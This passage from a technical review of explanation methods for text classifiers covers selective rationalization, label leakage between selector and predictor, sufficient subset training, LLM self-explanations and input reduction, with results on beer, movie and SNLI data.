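The first term of the loss grows with the error in the predicted rating. The second adds λ₁ for every kept word. The third adds λ₂ each time the selection starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words. During training, the method draws a few random selections for each review, computes the loss for each, and makes selections with lower loss more likely.

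Lei and colleagues tested this on the BeerAdvocate reviews. The ratings for different aspects of a beer tend to rise and fall together, so a network could predict the rating for appearance from praise for the taste. For each aspect, they therefore trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less closely related. The selector kept between 7 and 14 percent of the text. When the target was appearance, 96.3 percent of the words it kept came from sentences that people had marked as being about appearance. The corresponding figures were 95.1 percent for smell and 80.2 percent for palate. For the highest-weighted words of a network that weights words without dropping any, the figures were 80.6, 88.4 and 65.3 percent.

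Dropping words reduces accuracy. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) presents a selector with lower error than Lei and colleagues' when both keep little text, but a network given the full review was the most accurate.

The design guarantees that the kept words suffice for the predictor's output, because they are its whole input. No search can offer this guarantee. The predictor never sees the rest of the review, so there is nothing to mask or replace. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers value this design because a dropped word is certain to contribute nothing to the prediction.

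That is true of the predictor but not of the two networks together. The selector received every word, and the rationale doesn't show why it kept some and dropped others. Suppose it keeps "superb" from the four-word review and drops "dull". If the reviewer had written "unbearable" instead of "dull", the selector might have kept it, and the label might have been negative. The label can therefore depend on a word that the predictor never received.

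### How a full stop can carry the label

In the worst case, the selector does all the classifying and uses the kept word to signal its answer to the predictor. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), by researchers at IBM and MIT, describes a selector that keeps the last word of every positive review and the first word of every negative one. Given the four-word review, this selector would compute the total of 1.6 and keep only the final full stop. From a negative review it might keep "The". The predictor only has to learn that a full stop means "positive" and anything else means "negative". Together the two networks are as accurate as the selector, but the only explanation the reader gets for the positive prediction is a full stop.

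The cost function even favours this code. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. Keeping "superb" adds a penalty of λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 5λ₁, because the selection starts and stops once. Keeping the final full stop adds only λ₁ + λ₂ = 3λ₁, because the text ends before the selection has to stop.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove more generally that when a selector and a predictor train together, the best solution keeps at most one feature, and the choice of feature encodes the label. The proof assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as labels, and that every kept feature is penalized. In a demonstration on images of handwritten digits, an existing method kept one pixel out of 784 and still classified 96.0 percent of the images correctly. They then trained a separate evaluator on images with a random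 half of the pixels hidden, so that the choice of visible pixels revealed nothing about the digit. Given the same single pixels, the evaluator was right 11.4 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing would be.

They also prove that joint training tends to leave out features that only determine which other features count. In a sentence of the form "X but Y", for example, a selector could use "but" to find the second half and then keep only one opinion word from it. The predictor would get the label right without receiving "but", and the reader would not learn that the word mattered. On artificial data with one such feature, three jointly trained methods kept it in 24 to 62 percent of cases.

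### Leakage in beer reviews

Colour words were the first sign of leakage in sentiment models. The IBM and MIT researchers trained Lei and colleagues' method on short passages about a beer's appearance and allowed it to keep only a few words. From a positive passage that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it kept "dark-brown/black color". Most of these passages begin with the colour, so the selector can use some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. The predictor was right 76.4 percent of the time, compared with 82.3 percent for a network that received the full text. This may not be leakage, since reviewers may prefer the look of dark beers. But if it is, it would be much harder to notice than leakage through a full stop. Lei and colleagues' evaluation would have counted the colour words as correct, because they come from sentences about appearance.

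The researchers also trained another network on the dropped words to measure how much evidence the selector left behind. The table gives both networks' accuracy on passages about appearance, where a network given the full text was right 87.1 percent of the time. In two rows, the selector also received the label that a separate classifier predicted from the full text.

| How the selector chose | Accuracy from kept words | Accuracy from dropped words |
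|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| With the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| With the predicted label and a penalty for evidence left behind | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The third row is the clearest evidence of leakage. The kept words predict the label almost as well as the full text, but so do the dropped words. Dropping the same amount of text at random would have removed more of the evidence for the label.

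Liu and colleagues studied how such a code starts. They trained a selector to keep 10 percent of each beer review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments still classified about 95 percent of its training reviews correctly. A predictor trained on full reviews classified only about 58 percent correctly from the same fragments, so they contained little sentiment, although a predictor trained on full reviews may also do badly on fragments for other reasons. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised accidental patterns. Memorising them is a plausible first step towards a code, because the selector gets credit for any pattern the predictor has learned, meaningful or not, and so learns to repeat it. They also show a hand-picked example of a finished code, in which the rationale for a positive appearance rating is a single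 full stop.

### Remedies for leakage

The IBM and MIT researchers' remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to train a third network to predict the label from the dropped words and to penalise the selector when that network succeeds. A selector that keeps only a full stop is penalised because it drops "superb" and "moving". This resembles Carter and colleagues' third criterion, under which the words outside the sufficient sets must no longer support the decision. The penalty also discourages short explanations. If a reviewer praises the film three times, one passage would suffice, but the selector has to keep all three.

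Jethani and colleagues instead prevent the two networks from developing a code by training the predictor only on random selections, so it cannot learn what the selector's choices mean. On the digits, the predictor was right 93.8 percent of the time with the selector's pixels, and the separate evaluator was right 86.7 percent of the time with the same pixels. On the artificial data, the selector now always kept the deciding feature. Long reviews would be harder because the random selections keep each feature with a probability of one half. A 150-word review would almost always retain more than 50 words, so the predictor would get almost no training on sets of five or six, and the problem of strange inputs would return.

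Other remedies make meaningless words less useful as signals. In *FR* (2022), the selector and the predictor share the part of the network that turns words into numbers. If that part learns to ignore punctuation when selecting, the predictor can't distinguish a full stop from a comma. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) adds a rival selector trained to produce similar selections from reviews with the opposite label. Every review has a full stop, so the rival can easily copy that signal.

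Liu and colleagues use an attacker, an additional selector trained to pick words from a review that make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as "positive", the attacker can select only the full stop from a negative review. The attacks often succeeded against Lei and colleagues' method. That alone doesn't prove leakage, because a mixed review also contains real evidence for the opposite label, such as "dull" in the four-word review.

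To remove the code, they train the predictor to output 0.5 for whatever the attacker selects. Suppose the predictor receives full stops equally often from the selector, on positive reviews with a target of 1, and from the attacker, on negative reviews with a target of 0.5. Its best output for a full stop is then 0.75. "Superb" is rare in negative reviews, so the attacker can seldom use it, and the output for "superb" stays close to 1. The selector therefore does better with "superb" than with a full stop. After this training, attacks succeeded only about half the time. The kept words also overlapped more with the words that people had marked, raising the F1 score by up to 9 points on the beer reviews and by up to 13.6 points on a set of hotel reviews. The F1 score combines the share of kept words that are marked with the share of marked words that are kept.

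The problem has grown with larger networks. Liu and colleagues ran the shared-encoder method from *FR* with both a small recurrent network and BERT, keeping about a tenth of each review. The F1 scores for appearance, aroma and palate were 50.8, 64.2 and 60.2 with the small network, but only 26.4, 34.8 and 30.9 with BERT. Adding the attacker raised BERT's scores to 33.6, 40.5 and 33.3. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) also notes that selectors built on pretrained language models tend to produce poor rationales. Human markings are an imperfect standard, and BERT may use other words for good reasons, but a more capable network is also better at inventing a code. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) similarly attributes leakage in general to powerful selectors learning to exploit quirks of the predictor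 that people can't see.

### Sufficient subset training

In 2025, Bassan and colleagues introduced sufficient subset training, which uses one network with two outputs. The first is the label, and the second is a number between 0 and 1 for every word. The words at or above a threshold, such as 0.5, form the explanation.

Each training step runs the network twice. The first pass uses the full review and produces a label and a set of words. The second pass keeps those words, replaces all the others, and checks whether the label stays the same. Three losses are then added together:

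$$L = L_{pred} + \lambda L_{faith} + \xi L_{card}$$

The prediction loss L_pred is large when the label for the full review is wrong. The faithfulness loss L_faith is large when the second pass gives a low probability to the label from the first pass. This loss uses the network's own label even if it is wrong, because the words have to explain what the network predicted. The size loss L_card is the sum of the numbers in the second output. The weights λ and ξ control the balance between the three losses.

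Suppose the second output for the four-word review is 0.9 for "superb", 0.6 for "moving", 0.3 for "dull", 0.2 for "thin" and 0.1 for each of the 15 neutral words. The explanation is {superb, moving}, and the size loss is 3.5. If the second pass gives "positive" a probability of 0.95, the faithfulness loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If it gives 0.40, the loss is 0.92, and training will push the network towards choosing a different set or changing its prediction for this one.

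Bassan and colleagues trained one version of BERT with words replaced by the mask symbol and another with words replaced by random ones. The table compares both versions with searches on an ordinary BERT classifier, using the IMDB reviews.

| Method | Share of words kept | Label kept with masks | Label kept with random words | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.12% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 22.4 |
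| Sufficient input subsets | 22.57% | 97.89% | 88.97% | 14.9 |
| Sufficient subset training, masks | 28.96% | 98.05% | – | about 0.001 |
| Sufficient subset training, random words | 49.7% | – | 95.67% | about 0.001 |

The trained network would explain all 25,000 test reviews in less than a minute, while the search for sufficient input subsets would take more than 100 hours. But training the network takes about twice as much computation as usual, and accuracy fell by 0.89 percentage points with masks and 0.87 with random words.

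The trained network's explanations are not clearly better on these reviews. With masks, the search kept the label almost as often as the network did, and its sets were smaller. With random words, the network kept the label more often, but its sets contained half the review. Their size may partly result from how training starts. In an experiment with digits, Bassan and colleagues found that with almost no penalty for size, the sets stayed at 50 percent of the input because the second output hardly moved from its random starting values. An arbitrary half of a long review may well preserve most labels too, so a comparison with random halves would be useful.

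The advantage was clearer on SNLI, a dataset where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With masks, the trained network's sets kept the label in 95.88 percent of cases, compared with 49.29 percent for the search. However, the network's sets were larger, with 39 percent of the words compared with 12.74 percent for the search.

One negative IMDB review shows how the words in an explanation depend on what replaces the rest. The reviewer finds the movie "really hard", describes wandering off from the TV, and ends with "Don't bother with it." When masks replace the other words, the explanation includes "don't" and "off" but not the phrases around them. When random words replace them, it includes "really hard" and "wandering off the tv". Bassan and colleagues suggest that random words can shift the label towards positive, so the kept words have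 to express the criticism more fully. Masks don't shift the label in the same way, so fragments are enough.

Sufficient subset training does not have Lei and colleagues' guarantee, because the label comes from the first pass, which uses the whole review. The network could also encode the label in its choice of words. It both chooses the words and learns to label reviews in which only those words remain, so it could learn to treat a full stop among masks as positive. The long sets for IMDB give no sign of this. On the digits, however, the version trained with random replacements kept only 0.65 percent of the pixels, about five per image, and preserved the label 99.11 percent of the time. An independent evaluator like the one Jethani and colleagues trained could show whether those five pixels resemble the digit or only encode it.

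The method also explains a newly trained model rather than an existing one. If a company wants to know why its classifier rejected a review last month, it cannot find out from a new network's sufficient words, even if both networks output the same label.

### Asking a language model which words mattered

A general-purpose language model can be prompted to label a review and list the words that decided the label. This requires no special training or access to the model's internals. But the list is generated text, so it may not reflect how the model produced the label. Several researchers have therefore tested whether the listed words affect the label.

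Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used two Tulu-2 models, versions of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models labelled Twitter posts as positive or negative and then explained each label in one of three ways: naming the most important word, redacting that word from the post, or changing one word to flip the label. In a separate session, the researchers gave the model the redacted or rewritten post and counted the explanation as faithful if the label flipped.

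Before any extra training, most explanations failed. Doi and colleagues then made training examples by redacting each word of a post in turn. The word whose redaction most lowered the probability of the label became the target answer. They trained the models on 50,000 of these examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions so that the models would not lose other skills. The table gives the share of explanations that flipped the label.

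| Task | 7B, before | 7B, after | 13B, before | 13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Redact the word | 10.2% | 27.1% | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Change one word | 17.3% | 24.1% | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training on the correct labels of the posts, without explanations, made little difference or lowered the scores. Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. After the larger model was trained only to name words in posts, its score for naming words rose by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on news topics. It also got better at redacting words and rewriting posts, without training on either. This makes it less likely that the model had learned a shortcut for only one kind of question.

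The low scores partly reflect how rarely redacting a single word can flip the label. The words in the training examples were found by trying every redaction, yet redacting them flipped the label in only 34.2 percent of the posts for the smaller model and 30.4 percent for the larger one. In the other posts, practically no single redaction would have worked. The smaller model's 30.0 percent after training is therefore close to the maximum possible with one word.

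These tests also measure whether a word is necessary rather than sufficient. A model that named "moving" in the four-word review would fail, even though that word alone is sufficient. When the models could name any number of words, the smaller model's score rose from 21.6 percent before training to 45.1 percent after.

Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, tested two larger models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 (70 billion parameters). They took 100 texts each from a set of Amazon reviews, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and IMDB. In one condition, the model named its most important words directly. In two others, it also wrote a counterfactual, a minimally changed version of the review meant to get the opposite label. It used the counterfactual to choose the words in one of these conditions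 and to revise a first list in the other.

To check the answer, the researchers masked the named words and asked the same model to fill the gaps so that the sentiment flipped. The words passed if the model then gave the completed review the opposite label. This tests whether the named words form a flipping set.

With GPT-4o and direct questions, one word passed for 69 percent of the Amazon reviews, and three words passed for 93 percent. For the IMDB reviews, which average over 200 words, three words passed for only 44 percent and five words for 68 percent. Writing a counterfactual first raised these figures to at most 46 and 70 percent. With Llama 3, five words passed for 72 percent of the IMDB reviews after a direct question and for up to 80 percent with a counterfactual.

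Tan and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals can help, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4o's gain of two points is a difference of two reviews out of 100. The test is also lenient, since the model can put almost anything into a gap. If it had named "cast" in "a superb cast", it could replace that word to make "a superb waste of a cast that deserved better". The researchers compared the three ways of asking with one another but not with randomly chosen words, so the success rates don't show how much naming the right words helped.

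Neither study checks sufficiency, though it would be easy to give the model only the named words and see whether the label stays the same. *Monetizing Currency Pair Sentiments through LLM Explainability* (Limonad, Fournier and colleagues, 2024) builds this check into a method for explaining a separate sentiment classifier. A language model proposes a fixed number of words from a news item, and the classifier labels those words alone. If the label differs from the original, the method reports this to the language model, which tries again, up to a set number of attempts. The method returns either words that passed the test or no explanation, so a poor proposal adds time but cannot result in an insufficient set. Limonad and colleagues used the words to help predict exchange rates and measured the quality of those predictions, but not how often the first proposal was sufficient.

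### Language models with an exact checker

A language model that can test its proposals might also be able to shorten them to a minimal set. *Procedure without Judgment* studied this with access rules for software instead of reviews. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten facts, such as the target website and whether the data includes passwords. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a checker can determine with certainty whether a set of facts is sufficient whatever the other facts are. The language model receives the request and the decision but not the rules, and it has 30 turns to try altered requests or submit a set to the checker.

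Without further guidance, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 found an exact minimal set in 58 percent of 120 cases and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 16 percent. Their most common mistake was including one fact too many. Adding a sentence that told the model to remove any fact unnecessary for the decision raised the results to 75 and 43 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 50 percent, mostly because it broke the required answer format in 55 cases. It was right in 92 percent of the other 65.

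A simple program does better than all of these models. Like Ignatiev and colleagues' search, it tries to drop each fact in turn, and it finds a minimal set every time with ten calls to the checker. The researchers used 2,000 records of this procedure to train Qwen3-4B, a small model that had found no exact sets before training. It then found them in 92 percent of the test cases. On three sets of rules it had not trained on, 94 percent of its answers were sufficient, but only 48 percent were minimal. Haiku, with the added sentence, was exact in all 47 of those cases. The small model had learned to make about ten checks even when there were only three facts to test. The researchers also tried further training with a reward for exact answers. The model that had reached 92 percent learned nothing from it, because its attempts at any one case all got the same score, so there was no better attempt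 to favour. They also tried it on copies of Qwen3-4B trained on 148 records of larger Claude models solving the task. In one run, the share of exact answers rose from 53 to 56 percent, and in another it fell to 6 percent.

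## The view that very short sufficient sets reveal faults in the model

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found that models often give the same answer when almost all the words are removed and the rest make no sense to a person. They concluded that such sets expose a fault in the model and do not explain its answer. Most of the methods described so far, by contrast, favour short sets on the assumption that a short explanation is a good one.

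### Deleting words until the answer would change

Their method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important word of a text and stops just before the model's answer would change. The importance of a word is the confidence that the model loses without it:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here f(y | x) is the probability the model gives its original answer y, and x₋ᵢ is the text without word i. To save time, Feng and colleagues estimate this difference from the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word's embedding. They also use a beam search with up to five candidates to make the text as short as they can. Input reduction deletes words and stops at the first failure, whereas Carter and colleagues' search masks words and continues until none are left.

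In the four-word review, "dull" has an importance of −0.12, because deleting it raises the probability of a positive label from 0.83 to 0.95. The method deletes "dull" first, then "thin", the neutral words and "moving". It stops when only "superb" is left, with a 0.92 probability of a positive label.

Feng and colleagues ran their main experiments on three tasks in which the input has two parts, and they reduced only one part. In SQuAD, a model answers a question about a paragraph by picking out a phrase, and they reduced the question. In SNLI, they reduced the second of the two sentences. In VQA, a model answers a question about an image, and they reduced the question. The reduced texts averaged 2.27, 1.50 and 2.30 words, respectively. Confidence fell slightly on the first two tasks and rose on the third.

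Their best-known example is a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla, who took money from John Jacob Astor to develop a lighting system but spent it on his experiments in Colorado Springs. When asked what Tesla spent Astor's money on, the model gave the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. It gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was reduced to the word "did". In an SNLI example, the first sentence describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the model classified the single word "dancing" as contradicting it.

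The rise in confidence is less surprising than it looks, because input reduction first deletes the words that lower confidence. Confidence therefore rises even in the four-word classifier, which has no hidden faults. The model also still had the whole paragraph about Tesla. A reader who saw that paragraph without the question might well guess that the answer has something to do with Colorado Springs, though it is odd that the model was so sure.

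### People given the same words

Feng and colleagues tested whether the reduced texts contain enough information for a person, using 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the original versions and another group answered the reduced ones. Other workers saw each original with two shortened versions, one produced by input reduction and one by randomly deleting words until the same number remained, and chose the version they preferred.

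| Task | Human score, full text | Human score, reduced text | Chose the reduced text over the random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, sentence follows | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

Human scores fall sharply on SQuAD and VQA, but comparing them with the model's scores is unfair. The search kept only deletions that preserved the model's answer, so the model's accuracy could not fall. A search guided by one person's answers would preserve that person's accuracy too. The last column, which avoids this problem, shows that people found the words kept by input reduction about as sensible as words kept at random, except on VQA.

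### Overconfidence as the cause

In one example, the problem appears with the first word deleted. The paragraph says that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction first deletes "Broncos", so the question no longer identifies a team. A sensible model would then divide its confidence between the two places, but this one stays about 90 percent confident in Stanford. Because the deletion barely lowers that confidence, the method ranks "Broncos" as the least important word.

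Feng and colleagues blame the model for this, not the method. Training rewards a network for giving a high probability to the right answer on complete inputs. It includes no inputs for which every answer is wrong, so the network never learns to assign them low confidence. Image researchers call such inputs rubbish examples when a network classifies them confidently but a person would put them in no class. Feng and colleagues got similar results with versions of the SQuAD model saved early in training, which is some evidence that the confidence does not come from overfitting, where a network fits its training data too closely.

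The second cause they name is that the importance of the remaining words can change abruptly after each deletion. In a question about which company "won free advertisement", the word "advertisement" was the most important at one step and the least important at the next, although only an unimportant word had been deleted. A ranking of the words in the full text can therefore look sensible even when the reduction ends in nonsense.

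### Training a model to be unsure

If overconfidence is the cause, the remedy is to teach the model doubt. Feng and colleagues reduced every training example and then trained the models further to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde x} H\big(f(y \mid \tilde x)\big)$$

The first sum rewards correct answers on complete inputs. In the second, x̃ is a reduced input and H is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. The weight λ sets the balance between the two.

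| Task | Words left, before | Words left, after | Model accuracy, before | Model accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61% | 61.54% |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71% | 85.72% |
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41% | 78.03% |

Accuracy hardly changed and the reduced texts got longer. The question about Tesla shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. The training penalises confidence on short texts, so longer ones are largely to be expected, and the human scores are a better check. They rose from 31.72 to 51.61 on SQuAD and from 40.60 to 51.85 on VQA. On SNLI the changes were small, and the score for one of the three labels fell by about two points. Training on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths did not help, which suggests that the models have to be trained to be less confident on the particular fragments that mislead them.

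Training a model to recognise meaningless texts addresses the problem better than adjusting its confidence in general. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) tried three standard methods for making RoBERTa's confidence match its accuracy. All three worked on ordinary texts, but the model kept its original answer on meaningless ones nearly as often as before. They then added meaningless texts labelled "invalid" to the training data. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, this led RoBERTa to recognise 96.35 percent of the invalid texts, while its accuracy on real sentences fell from 94.04 to 92.78 percent.

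### Whether sentiment is different

A reader can learn something about a review from the word "superb" alone, but nothing about a question from "did". A one-word set therefore suggests a fault in a sentiment classifier only if the word is strange. Feng and colleagues' remedy could even do harm here, because it would train a classifier to be unsure about "superb", which justifies a confident guess.

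Feng and colleagues applied input reduction to the IMDB reviews and report "similar results", but they give no figures. They say they chose tasks with two-part inputs because one or two words obviously cannot be enough for those tasks. This makes the demonstration clear, but it does not show how often a sentiment classifier's sets are nonsensical.

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) applied input reduction to an ordinary BERT classifier for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and counted how often only stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") remained. This happened for 4.8 percent of the sentences, or 12.8 percent when they used a beam search to find shorter texts. These figures are only a rough guide to how often the sets are uninformative. Most sets contained at least one other word, but that word could have been as uninformative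 as "film". The stop word list also includes "not", which is some evidence of a negative review, so some of the sets counted may have been informative. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied the method to BERT models that judge the sentiment towards one aspect of a product or restaurant, and found that most of the reduced texts it discusses were meaningful.

Gupta and colleagues' results look more damaging than they are. They deleted the least important half of each sentence in the Treebank, and RoBERTa gave 82.5 percent of the remnants the same label as the full sentence. Shuffling the words preserved 84.8 percent of the labels. Across all their alterations, the model's average confidence was 99.13 percent. They argue that no label is correct for such texts, because crowd workers marked nearly all of them as incomprehensible. But an incomprehensible sentence can still express an opinion.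 Most people would call "acting the awful was" negative. Gupta and colleagues also asked people to label only altered sentence pairs like those in SNLI, not altered reviews. Their example "a–n won do to franchise." is stronger evidence of a fault, because RoBERTa labeled it negative with 99.96 percent confidence although hardly anything in it is a criticism.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran the closest equivalent for sentiment of Feng and colleagues' human test in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* They trained a selector and a predictor to use a fixed share of each movie review. Crowd workers then saw only the selected words from 100 reviews that the predictor had labelled correctly, and guessed the sentiment of each review. With 10 percent of the text, they were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when the words were chosen at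 random. The selected words became more useful than random ones as the share grew, and the benefit levelled off at about 40 percent of the text. This supports the sceptics, but a selector trained together with its predictor can also encode the label in its choice of words, so the result may not apply to sets found by a search.

A readable set can also point to a fault. Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, ran input reduction on a RoBERTa model that labels tweets as positive, neutral or negative. They then looked for Amazon reviews containing the remaining words. They counted a set as a shortcut if it usually appeared with the predicted label and worked well for the model on tweets, but the model did worse than usual on Amazon reviews containing it. Almost all the shortcuts they found contained ordinary sentiment words.

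| Word left | Amazon reviews with this word that got the same label | Change in F1 score on these reviews |
|---|---|---|
| worst (negative) | 97.5% | −25.4 |
| Excellent (positive) | 96.2% | −7.2 |
| Perfect (positive) | 96.0% | −12.9 |
| poor (negative) | 87.1% | −12.9 |

Many neutral reviews contain both praise and criticism, as in "I hate the wrapping, but it works pretty well." Haraguchi and colleagues suspect that the model picks up one of the two opinions and ignores the other. A reader who saw {worst} given as the explanation of a negative label would probably find it reassuring and miss this weakness. For sentiment, whether a set looks strange or sensible is therefore a poor guide to how well the model works.

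### Confident predictions from 5 percent of an image

One could argue against Feng and colleagues that the model may have good statistical reasons for relying on something that people find meaningless. Carter and colleagues examined this possibility in their image study. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "ship" and "airplane", and found sufficient sets of pixels for three types of network. On average, fewer than 5 percent of the pixels were enough for 99 percent confidence. When four people looked at images with only 5 percent of the pixels visible, they named the right class 19.2 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for complete images and 10 percent for guessing.

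Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in a part of the image that contains nothing meaningful to a person. In the larger ImageNet collection, the sufficient pixels for a pizza were mostly on the plate and the table, and those for a traffic light were in the sky. A network that relies on such pixels can do very well on a benchmark and fail elsewhere, for example when another round object is on the table.

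They trained new networks on images that contained only the selected 5 percent of pixels, to show that the patterns do not arise only because networks are overconfident.

| Type of network | Trained and tested on full images | On the selected 5% | On a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.49% | 50.25% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.96% | 51.27% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 92.60% | 53.66% |

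They conclude that the sparse patterns are valid statistics of the benchmark, because a network that learns them from the training images also classifies new images correctly. Feng and colleagues had not checked whether the same is true of their reduced texts. If the conclusion is right, the fault lies largely in the data, and uncertainty training alone would not remove it.

The result has another possible explanation. An existing network chose the pixels by looking at the whole image and preserving its own prediction, so the choice of pixels can itself reveal that prediction, as with the selector that kept a full stop. The new networks may have learned to use this signal. Consistent with this, five ResNet20 networks trained on the selected pixels performed almost identically on a set of blurred and otherwise corrupted images, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points, compared with 0.52 for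 five trained on full images. One would expect this if the networks trained on selected pixels were all reproducing the predictions of the network that chose them. Random pixels can't reveal a prediction, and networks trained on them still reached about 50 percent accuracy, five times the rate of guessing. CIFAR-10 therefore contains useful statistics that people can't see, but probably fewer than the middle column suggests.

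Carter and colleagues also found that misclassified images had consistently smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones. The networks were less confident about the misclassified images, so they should have needed more pixels, not fewer, to reach the threshold. Averaging the outputs of several networks made the sets larger and the predictions more accurate. Comparing the set sizes of correctly and incorrectly classified reviews would test the sceptics' view more directly than asking whether the words look odd.

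### Why a strange set may still be accurate

If a model relies on meaningless patterns, an accurate explanation of its predictions has to include them. Carter and colleagues therefore warn against methods that steer explanations towards what people expect, because they could make a bad model appear to work as intended. For example, a method biased towards words about smell would have hidden the set {budweiser, rice} that they found for low aroma ratings.

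One of Feng and colleagues' own results also suggests that very short sufficient sets reflect patterns in the data. They gave 150 reduced SNLI sentences to a second network with a different design, and it made the same prediction for 81.3 percent of them. With three labels, chance agreement would be about a third. A pattern in the data would explain this agreement better than a quirk of one network, and SNLI is known for such patterns. Paid workers wrote the second sentence of each pair, and a model can often predict the label from that sentence alone.

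The sceptics' observation therefore has two possible explanations. The network may respond arbitrarily to fragments because it has never learned to handle them, in which case the leftover word reveals little about the original prediction. Or it may have learned a real but unwanted association, in which case the leftover word can help anyone who wants to repair the model or the data. People can't tell which explanation is right from how odd the word looks. It helps to check whether the word is correlated with the label in the training data, as "rice" would have to be in the beer reviews, and whether the model makes more mistakes on new texts that contain it, as Haraguchi and colleagues did.

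Text that looks like noise to people can have meaning for a language model. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes a search for unreadable strings that can replace ordinary passages. When models answered questions about these strings, they kept 82.0 percent of their normal accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6 percent on a set of mathematical problems. Human readability is therefore the wrong test of whether a text contains information for a model. The results don't show that "did" has a hidden meaning, because the search looked for strings that preserve a passage's content.

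### Tests on newer language models

Large language models also keep their answers when much of the input is missing. According to *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), researchers could delete 61 percent of the tokens (words or parts of words) in an average human-written prompt without changing how the model continued it. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that prompts containing worked examples could lose 65.3 percent of their characters on average without changing the content of the output. The two models with about 70 billion parameters tolerated the largest cuts, around 80 percent or more. Much of this is harmless because prompts contain redundant text, and the remaining third is still much longer than a single word.

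How much of its input a model can do without depends on the task. A few strong words can be enough to classify a text, but a calculation fails if one number or condition is missing. In *FrugalPrompt*, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) deleted the half of each input that a small BERT model had rated least important and gave the rest to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. With the better of their two ways of rating words, accuracy on a text classification task fell from 94.9 to 92.1 percent, while the success rate on mathematical problems fell from 78.6 to 14.6 percent.

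Missing words also affect newer models. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) filtered questions by part of speech before giving them to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell when they removed words such as "the", "of" and "must", and it collapsed when only nouns and numbers were left. Most of the commercial models also wrote longer answers to the shortened questions. The study used a fixed filter to choose the words, so a search might still find very short sufficient sets for the same models.

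*Mirage* (2026), by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, tested whether models notice that an image is missing by asking about images that had not been supplied. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others described the absent images with full confidence in more than 60 percent of cases. On six benchmarks, four such models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without the images. Feng and colleagues had done nearly the reverse, keeping the image and removing words from the question. When the *Mirage* researchers told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell, so it had behaved differently when it acted as if the image were there. Models far more capable than those of 2018 were therefore still overconfident on incomplete inputs.

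But a model can also reach a right answer from an incomplete input through good reasoning. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. GPT-5 was right 55.7 percent of the time on school science questions, well above chance. The written reasoning of three models included some superficial tricks, such as picking the odd number out, but more often the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in 83 percent of the cases where it answered correctly, compared with 9 percent of those where it answered wrongly. The written reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer, but superficial tricks alone don't easily explain this difference.

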